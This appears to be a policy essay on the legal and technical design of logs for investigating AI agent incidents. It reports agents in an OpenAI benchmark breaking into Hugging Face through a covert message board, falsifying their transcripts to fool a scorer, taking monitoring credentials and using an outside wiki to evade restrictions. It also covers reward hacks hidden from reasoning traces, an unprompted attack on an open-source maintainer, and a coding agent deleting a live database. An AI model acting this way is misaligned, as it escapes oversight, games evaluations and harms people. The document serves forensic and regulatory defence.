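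Existing logging tools have different gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging in detail. The approaches commonly recorded inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer recorded the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action, and links between agents were recorded inconsistently. An investigator might therefore have a full account of what each of two agents did but be unable to show which had instructed the other.

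Most approaches logged activity inside the agent's own software. A smaller group recorded traffic at an outside boundary, such as a gateway. Boundary records can capture actions that the agent's software misses, but they often lack the context to explain them. Very few approaches combined the two methods.

Wang and colleagues warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded at the time. Some tools generate a plausible account of an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but investigators should label that account as an inference.

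More logging does not always help either. According to Wang and colleagues, the evidence an analyst needs depends on the question, and researchers have not yet worked out the minimum for each. Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which conclusions the remaining records no longer support. Until someone does this for agent incidents, any list of fields in a statute will rest partly on judgement.

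### What to put in a statute and what to leave to standards

Section 12 of UETA names no technology, and a law on agent logs can do the same while requiring much more. It could require that someone be able to detect any later change to an entry without relying on the deployer or its custodian. A hash chain with outside checkpoints would meet this requirement. Write-once storage at an independent company, or receipts signed by the services the agent used, might also meet it.

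The statute should not require a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. The statute can avoid that problem by specifying who may receive checkpoints.

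The statute should at least outline what the log must contain, which legislators can do without choosing a file format. It should require the arguments and results of tool calls in readable form, since a firm could otherwise comply by logging only their hashes. The statute should also require the model's version, a record of each approval tied to the arguments of the approved action, and an entry made before any action that spends money, sends a message or deletes data.

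The hash function, field names and exact method of converting an entry to bytes before hashing are better set by standards than by statute, because engineers will need to revise them and a legislature would be slow to do it. Sharif requires one conversion method based on JSON, a common text format. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format because they think JSON makes it too easy for the same data to produce different hashes. Wang and colleagues add that fields that look alike in two systems can have different meanings.

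A regulator could set the interval between checkpoints, since UETA already allows regulators to add requirements for records within their jurisdiction. At one action per second, a checkpoint every 100 actions leaves less than two minutes of the log uncovered, while a daily checkpoint could leave thousands of actions open to undetected changes. The law should treat a missing checkpoint as a breach and require the recipient to report it. Otherwise, a firm whose agent caused an incident at noon could skip that evening's checkpoint to gain more time to alter the log.

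## Can an outsider check a log the agent's own software wrote?

A checkpoint held by an auditor can prove that nobody has changed the log since the firm sent the checkpoint. But the log may already have been wrong or incomplete, because the harness usually writes it and there is often no other record of the run. Dai and colleagues call such a log hearsay because it is only the harness's account of its own actions. They measured how much an outsider can learn from one and how often the outsider notices when it is false.

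### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three had an append-only log that only the framework itself wrote, in one case with a checksum.

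A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and found no such record either. Human annotators checked only other features of the frameworks, so the result depends on the two models having read the code correctly. It also covers only what the frameworks provide. A firm that runs one behind its own mail gateway still has an outside record of the agent's emails.

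The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and modified aider to write false records while it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The chain verified on all 28 false records.

### What readers could tell from the logs

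In the main experiment, five harnesses each attempted fourteen small software repairs twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Eight of the tasks imitated failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 drove the 140 primary runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro another 140, and GPT-5.5 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

Three models read the records one at a time, and human volunteers repeated parts of the work. Readers had to say what steps the agent took, what fault it was trying to fix, and whether anyone had altered the record. Besides the log, they received the output of the failing test from before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

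For the question about alteration, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. Each change removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for something that never happened.

| Reader | Named the fault, primary runs | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
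| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs helped the models find the fault. With only the final code, no model identified it in more than 17% of runs. Sonnet did as well with the log alone as with the log and the two outside items.

Readers were much worse at noticing a false record. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine ones. Sonnet was the best at telling the two apart, and it still missed half of the alterations. These rates are for careful tampering, and cruder changes would be easier to catch. The researchers had refined their method over five rounds, until another session of Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, could barely tell which was altered.

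Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet directly whether aider's deliberately false records were faithful accounts. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, which is close to guessing. It flagged the invented statement in all 14 records that contained it. But when asked only what happened in the run, Sonnet had quoted the same statement every time as the agent's own report. An investigator with no reason to be suspicious could easily do the same.

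The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label the ones supported by something other than the agent's own words. Sonnet labeled 87% of its quotations this way, but a mechanical check found that 69% qualified. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek (94% against 48%) and Gemini (96% against 41%). Even the mechanical check was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had filed. In the purchasing case, a reader who made the same mistake might treat the agent's sentence "I ordered 100 parts as requested" as the supplier's confirmation.

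When the models listed the agent's steps, the median answer covered only 33% to 40% of its distinct actions on the relevant files, though nearly everything they listed had happened. The low coverage seems to come more from the models' short answers than from limits in the logs, because Sonnet and Gemini did hardly better when the researchers gave them the list of actions itself.

### A ledger outside the harness

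A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer it runs on, and Dai and colleagues recorded both. A relay between harness and model copied every request and reply, and a monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the resulting ledger. A second writer, meaning a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run, produced it.

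Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. If a message appeared only in the ledger, the harness had left it out of the log, and if it appeared only in the log, someone had invented or rewritten it. The software needed a short set of rules for each log format, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

| Test | False records reported | Unaltered records flagged for false entries |
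|---|---|---|
| Aider writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered records from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered records from the GPT-5.5 runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under GPT-5.5, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those runs began. For the DeepSeek runs, they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, and without those exemptions the software would have flagged 37 unaltered records instead of one. Lax rules don't explain the clean result on the GPT-5.5 runs, because the software flagged every record that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different run.

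One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the relay had no copy of it. Such an alteration would matter a great deal to a purchasing firm, because its agent's last tool output could well be the supplier's confirmation, including the quantity. A second writer for such an agent should therefore also record outputs as the tools return them.

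The researchers also built a harness that changed a failed test result to a passed one before sending it to the model and the log, so the relay's copy was false too. But the monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The software stopped all 65 entries that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because it only checked whether the sentence had occurred. A stricter rule stopped the repeated entries in a second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. Repetition is a realistic risk for a purchasing agent, since a log that lists the same order twice contains only genuine text.

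Giving the model readers the ledger did not help them find the fault. Their success rate on the primary runs changed by two points or less. Dai and colleagues did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a patient reader might be able to find them. A law that requires a second record should probably also require someone to compare the two records with software.

### Tool calls missing from ordinary records

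The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects them all and asks for one. The log it then saves omits both the rejected calls and the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls were missing, spread across 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because they were sent together and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The other two remain unexplained.

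The absence of the refused calls hid what the model had tried to do, but it hid nothing the agent did to the files, because those calls never ran. If a purchasing agent tried to order 10,000 parts, was refused, and then ordered 1,000, an investigator would want to know about the first attempt. Nothing in these logs suggested a gap, and the researchers found it only because they had the ledger.

Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers compared with the ledger, only 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of them came from SWE-agent. An outsider with a single log cannot tell whether it is one of the 33.

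These results come from short coding tasks on five harnesses, all run by a single operator. The researchers sealed off the GPT-5.5 runs so that they could reach the outside world only through the relay. They also assumed that the operator was honest, since an operator who can rewrite the ledger can make it match a false log. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they could check the ledger against OpenAI's stored copies of the 708 model calls, and it matched exactly. The two harnesses added later send their requests differently, and OpenAI returned copies of only about three-quarters of those calls. A firm could not count on the provider's copy unless the provider had a duty to keep it.

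### One claim about a month of emails

Dai and colleagues ask whether a log is true. Zhao considers how to verify a broader claim, such as a firm's assurance that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. No one can check this claim as worded because it specifies no period, policy or records. Zhao therefore rewrites it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must have approved, in advance, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment.

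Three records bear on the claim, each with a different writer. The agent keeps its own log, a server records the permissions it issues, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. Before reading any of them, the auditor and the firm agree on how to reach a verdict:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email in March broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably cover every email in March, and each one complied.
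- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao then changes the available evidence and works out the verdict each time. The firm and its records are invented.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, with an approval step switched on | Claim undecidable, because settings do not record any emails |
| An email on 4 March; all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows prior approval | This email complied |
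| An email to a press address on 6 March; someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| An email with no permission in any surviving record; the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the same account |

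The press email alone disproves the claim, no matter how many other records are missing. Even if that email had complied, the claim would be unsupported until the auditor established that the gateway's log was complete for March, matched every delivery to a permission, filled the gap left by the lost hour and found out who sent the fourth email.

The lost hour raises a problem for a retention law. Zhao is right that a permission missing from a damaged log doesn't prove that nobody gave permission. But under this rule, a firm that loses logs showing a violation gets "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao treats the loss as a separate record-keeping failure and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty, which a statute would have to decide. It could penalise the loss itself, as SEC Rule 17a-4 does when a broker-dealer's records disappear early.

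### Why the firm's own log can never support the claim

Zhao proves that no method, however clever, can support a claim of this kind from the firm's own log alone. The proof compares two possible versions of March:

1. In one version, the agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent sends the same two emails and a third without permission, which it leaves out of the log. The claim is false.
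3. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version with two. An auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

The same argument works for a log of any length, because there could always be one more email that the agent did not record.

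An outsider could tell the two versions apart by checking the mail gateway's log, which would contain two emails in one version and three in the other. Signatures and hash chains would not help, because the firm signs the same two entries either way. A checkpoint with an outside auditor would not help either, because the auditor would receive the same fingerprint in both versions.

An outsider can't verify a person's approval of an email either if only the agent's software recorded it, because every record could look the same even if nobody had approved it. If an outside record of the approval omits the recipient, an outsider can't use it to check whether the person approved sending the email to that recipient.

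### How much the proof assumes

The reasoning is simple and correct, so the questions are about its assumptions and about how much the result matters in practice.

Zhao assumes that the firm may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. Aider's false records show that a harness can also add false entries. A log that may contain false entries is even weaker support for the firm, but that possibility also slightly weakens a finding that the firm broke its policy. The agent's own log entry for the press email is part of the evidence that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the same account. A firm would rarely forge evidence against itself, but a bug or an intruder could create a false entry.

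The assumption that the second writer is accurate and outside the firm's control is more doubtful. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the permission server. Those teams may be independent at a large bank, but at a company with one system administrator the separation hardly exists. Second writers also make mistakes, as when the storage migration destroyed an hour of permissions.

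Zhao treats an approval recorded under a signed-in account as that person's approval. This is reasonable when a person is at their own computer, but some agents operate a browser in which the user is already signed in. If such an agent can open the approval page and click the button, the permission server will record an approval that no person gave. To prevent this, the approval would have to come through something the agent cannot operate, such as the user's phone.

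The hardest condition to meet is that the second writer must record every action. Zhao presents an outside record as necessary but does not say that it is sufficient. Sufficiency would also require something like a gateway that no action can avoid. Dai and colleagues achieved this by cutting off every other connection. But a purchasing agent has to visit suppliers' websites, and if it has a general-purpose browser, it could bypass the mail gateway by sending a message through a web form. The firm would have to route all of the agent's traffic through a point where it is recorded, or limit its claim to emails sent through the gateway.

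"Supported" also means certain here, a stricter standard than courts or auditors apply. Zhao sets aside sampling and materiality, which auditors use to reach a reasonable conclusion without checking everything. An "undecidable" log can still be good evidence. US courts generally admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, and an entry that embarrasses the firm that wrote it is usually believable. For example, if the firm's log shows an order for 1,000 parts, few people will doubt that the agent placed it.

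The proof matters most for claims that something never happened, such as "our agent never contacts strangers" or "a manager approves every payment", which firms like to make and regulators like to require. An investigator usually has a narrower question about one event, and a log can help answer it even if it could never prove that the agent behaved well for a month. But the proof applies in full when the answer depends on something being absent from the log, such as a second order.

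### Reasoning traces

A second writer can show that a model wrote a particular reasoning trace, but not that the trace gives the real reason for what the agent did. An analysis by Google suggests that training can also make traces less candid.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might edit the test instead of fixing the program. If training discourages a model from writing about shortcuts, the model can stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

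That appears to be what happened. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change.

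This small run did not go into any product, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that firms use. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' reasoning more than once ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or reasoning trace). It warns that a misleading trace may lead people to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error, and that later models could partly inherit the habit if their training starts from such traces.

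An investigator cannot tell a candid trace from a misleading one by reading the log. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in its trace that the firm needs 1,000 parts to qualify for a discount, and does not mention the hidden instructions on the supplier's page. The discount may have been the reason for the order, or the model may have followed the instructions and written a more acceptable reason. An exact copy of the trace does not show which happened. Repeated runs with and without the hidden text would be better evidence of the cause, and it would help to know whether the provider had ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Only the provider can supply that information, so a law that requires firms to keep traces should require providers to disclose it.

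### The order for 1,000 parts with a second record

In the purchasing case, the accuracy test in Section 12 of UETA would forbid the firm from presenting a log as accurate if someone had later changed 1,000 to 100. This protection is useful because people are most tempted to edit a log after an incident. Most other problems the log could have would not breach the standard.

| Problem with the log | Does the log meet Section 12's accuracy test? | Would a hash chain with an outside checkpoint reveal it? | Would a second writer's record reveal it? |
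|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes 1,000 to 100 after the checkpoint | No | Yes | Yes, if that record includes the quantity |
| The harness never logs a second order | Yes | No | Yes, if the order passed through the second writer |
| The harness logs an approval that nobody gave | Yes | No | Yes, if a separate system records approvals |
| The harness changes the supplier's reply before the model and the log receive it | Yes | No | Only if the second writer recorded the reply as it arrived |
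| The agent places an order by a route nobody records | Yes | No | No |
| The model's stated reason is not the real one | Yes | No | No |

A second system that records the agent's actions therefore adds evidence that the agent's log is complete and that the logged actions happened, but only for actions that pass through that system. An investigator still needs the agent's log for context, such as the web page the agent had just read.

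Keeping a second record need not be difficult. Dai and colleagues built theirs from standard parts and about 230 lines of code, plus the rules for each log format. Their ledger needed to be about as large as the logs it checked, but it took up nearly three times the space because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step. Privacy may be the bigger problem, since a full ledger is another copy of every customer detail and confidential file the agent handled.

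Zhao suggests a cheaper arrangement. Each firm would name a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences and routinely compare the two records. The second record would contain only the fields needed for the comparison. For the purchasing agent, these might be the supplier, part number, quantity, time and approval. A mail gateway, a payment company or the supplier could hold the second record.

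Routinely comparing the two logs is at least as valuable as having the record. If the firm in Zhao's example had compared them every night, it would have learned of the fourth email the next day, when the gateway might still have had the details that identify the sender. A statute could require this comparison for any agent that spends money or sends messages outside the firm, and require the firm to record each mismatch and its explanation for it.

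## Reconstructing the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared records they had kept separately and realised they were investigating the same attack. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the incident from different records, so comparing their accounts shows what each kind of record contributed.

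The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package store inside OpenAI's network. They used the store to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers and copy private data and source code.

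### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's automated alert system flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company learned what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched. It also recognised the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model powered it or who was running it.

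Commercial models blocked much of this analysis because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers, which many smaller firms could not easily do.

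Hugging Face got some of its evidence by luck. The agents had taken over a server that belonged to neither company and used it as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It matched these with its own platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Without the recovered logs, Hugging Face would have had only its own record of the attack.

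### How the two companies' records matched

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It also reported that its own investigation had found the same account and the network address of OpenAI's package store.

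Two credentials, one account and one address were therefore enough to connect the incidents. All are short identifiers that an ordinary log can record, and nobody needed to read a model's reasoning to match them.

OpenAI also had earlier records of the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and get forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store. It took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A duty to keep logs would not have helped here, because OpenAI already had the logs and people had looked at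 some of them.

OpenAI preserved the old store's contents when it shut the store down, which probably made the early history much easier to recover. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff, in a talk on 5 August, traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI's technical report dated the first file to 20 April and the first message to 12 May.

OpenAI then used records that no victim or customer would have. It reviewed reasoning traces and outputs from millions of past training and test runs, and found that cheating had become more common during the training that helped cause the incident. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

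### What outside investigators established

OpenAI also let in three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full, unsummarised reasoning.

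Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues found from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it on tasks they believed were impossible. Their account is better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote to one another before and during the attack, but it is still an interpretation because reasoning traces can be misleading.

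The records also had gaps:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these, and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the test environment had erased it. To measure the loss, the investigators took 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
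- Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not tell why.

The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this set, and in mid-August OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. Only during their last visit did the investigators learn that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. A law that gives investigators access to logs should therefore let them choose, or at least see, the search terms.

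Nobody could read all of this in six days, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. Sol made serious mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

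OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the seven questions the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. Investigators with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about that.

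### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, researchers modified a harness to make it write false records, whereas at OpenAI the agents falsified their own records. They found a way to interfere with the system that carried out their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one case, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

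Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect, so the investigators could not rule it out.

OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contain false output, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the graders and monitors use separate logs.

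A hash chain would not have exposed these entries. A second writer could have, but only if it recorded the commands that actually ran and the agents could not interfere with it. Preventing interference may be difficult. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to edit or delete messages. They thought it unlikely that any attempt had succeeded, but could not rule it out.

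### Incidents found months later

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began publishing reports of other incidents in which its models had misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can leave incidents out. By mid-October the list had 19 entries, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the newest entries critical and had discovered both only months after they happened.

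| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | June | Weeks before it became public | Early September |
| A model bypasses a government website's controls and downloads 24 years of hospital-bed data (critical) | June | August or September | Mid-October |
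| A model accesses and changes internal systems while looking up public data (critical) | June | August or September | Mid-October |
| A model pays for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | September | Mid-October |

Some providers delete customers' records after 30 days by default. On that schedule, the logs of both critical incidents would have been deleted before OpenAI noticed anything, because the shortest possible gap, from 30 June to 1 August, is 32 days. The log of the cryptocurrency payment would have been deleted in late July, more than a month before OpenAI discovered the payment.

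The same deletion schedule would have damaged the Hugging Face investigation. When OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, all records from before 20 June would already have been deleted, including the first messages on the board. By mid-August, when the outside investigators received their fuller set of transcripts, records of the attack itself would also have been old enough to delete. OpenAI would presumably have suspended deletion by then, but a company can do that only once it knows there is something to investigate.

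Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, logs of all five incidents in the table would still have existed when OpenAI discovered them. Anyone who depends on public disclosure would have less time before the logs expired. The log of the payment on 26 June would last until 26 December, about ten weeks after the public learned of the incident. The oldest entry on OpenAI's list dates from January, and a log kept for six months would have expired by the end of July, before OpenAI launched its reporting scheme in September.

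A one-year minimum would have covered every delay in the table with several months to spare. But the table includes only incidents that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so typical delays may well be longer.

The wiki incident became public because outsiders had their own record of it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers found the agents' posts on the site, along with visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. The site's administrator had been deleting the pages in alphabetical order, and one agent created a backup page beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The administrator was only tidying up and had no duty to keep the pages. Outside records can be lost this way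 because their owners may not realise that they are evidence.

### Re-running a scenario to find a cause

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to investigate an incident of its own by experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a test of agents' hacking ability. The agents had internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

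For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that it thought the project was part of the test. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

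This is good evidence against the idea that the model didn't know it could hurt someone, although it may not have believed what AISI told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

AISI could run this experiment because it had designed the original test. It had the instructions and the setup, and it could still use Mythos 5 and compare it with newer models. The maintainer of the open-source project would have had only the submitted code and the messages from the fake accounts.

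The outside investigators at OpenAI could not do the same. OpenAI had locked down the research model behind most of the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The lockdown was a reasonable safety measure, but it ruled out a replay. A law could require the provider to keep such a model and let investigators run it in a secure setting.

According to The Decoder, METR recommends giving investigators access to the training data as well as the model, so that they can search the data for similar incidents. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the data to see how a model's behaviour changes. Only a developer could provide either, and the experiments would probably be expensive.

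Some explanations require less access. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and has an interest in reassuring customers, but a deployer can run a similar comparison if it has kept the exact instructions and harness version from the day of the incident.

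### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and nine seconds later the database and its backups were gone.

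According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway accepted the deletion request without asking for confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued access tokens with broad permissions. To check these criticisms, an investigator would need records from several companies. The table shows what each would normally hold.

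| Company | Its part in the incident | Records it would normally hold |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployed the agent | The instruction, its own rules for the agent, and the session as Cursor displayed it |
| Cursor | Supplied the harness | The full prompts, the tool calls and the software version |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model | The requests it received and the model's replies, possibly with the full reasoning |
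| Railway | Hosted the database | The deletion request, its exact time, the access token and what the request deleted |

Railway was in effect a second writer of the record, because it was outside the harness and received the request directly. Its record could confirm that the agent made only one call and show what the token allowed. But Railway was not a neutral custodian, because its design was part of the dispute. Its log should also settle the date of the deletion, on which public accounts differ. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 25 April, while Crane's post, apparently from that day, puts the deletion on the previous afternoon.

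Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, emphasized the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. An investigator should treat this text with caution. The model wrote it after the deletion, when asked to explain itself, so it is not a record of what led to the deletion. It is decent evidence that the agent had those rules in its instructions, but any reason it gave for ignoring them could be a guess.

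PocketOS depended on the companies involved for evidence and for its data, so their replies matter. According to ChatAI, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion. If that is right, Railway could recover data that its customer could not. By then PocketOS had been trying to rebuild its records by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, and a firm that attracted less attention might have waited much longer for both the data and an explanation.

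### What an ordinary firm would have had

The findings in these cases depended on very different levels of access. Like PocketOS, most firms that use agents have a session history, their own system logs and whatever their suppliers agree to share.

| Finding | Records or access behind it | Would an ordinary deployer have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of Hugging Face's systems the agents entered | Hugging Face's own logs, plus agent logs recovered from an outside server | Its own logs, yes; the agent's logs, if the harness saved them |
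| Whose agents they were | Matching credentials, account and network address in two companies' records | Yes, if both companies kept them and compared them |
| Hundreds of agents worked together | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Only for its own agents |
| The agents were trying to fool the scorer | Messages between agents and their full reasoning | Messages, perhaps; reasoning, usually only as a summary |
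| Cheating had increased during training | Records of millions of training and test runs | No |
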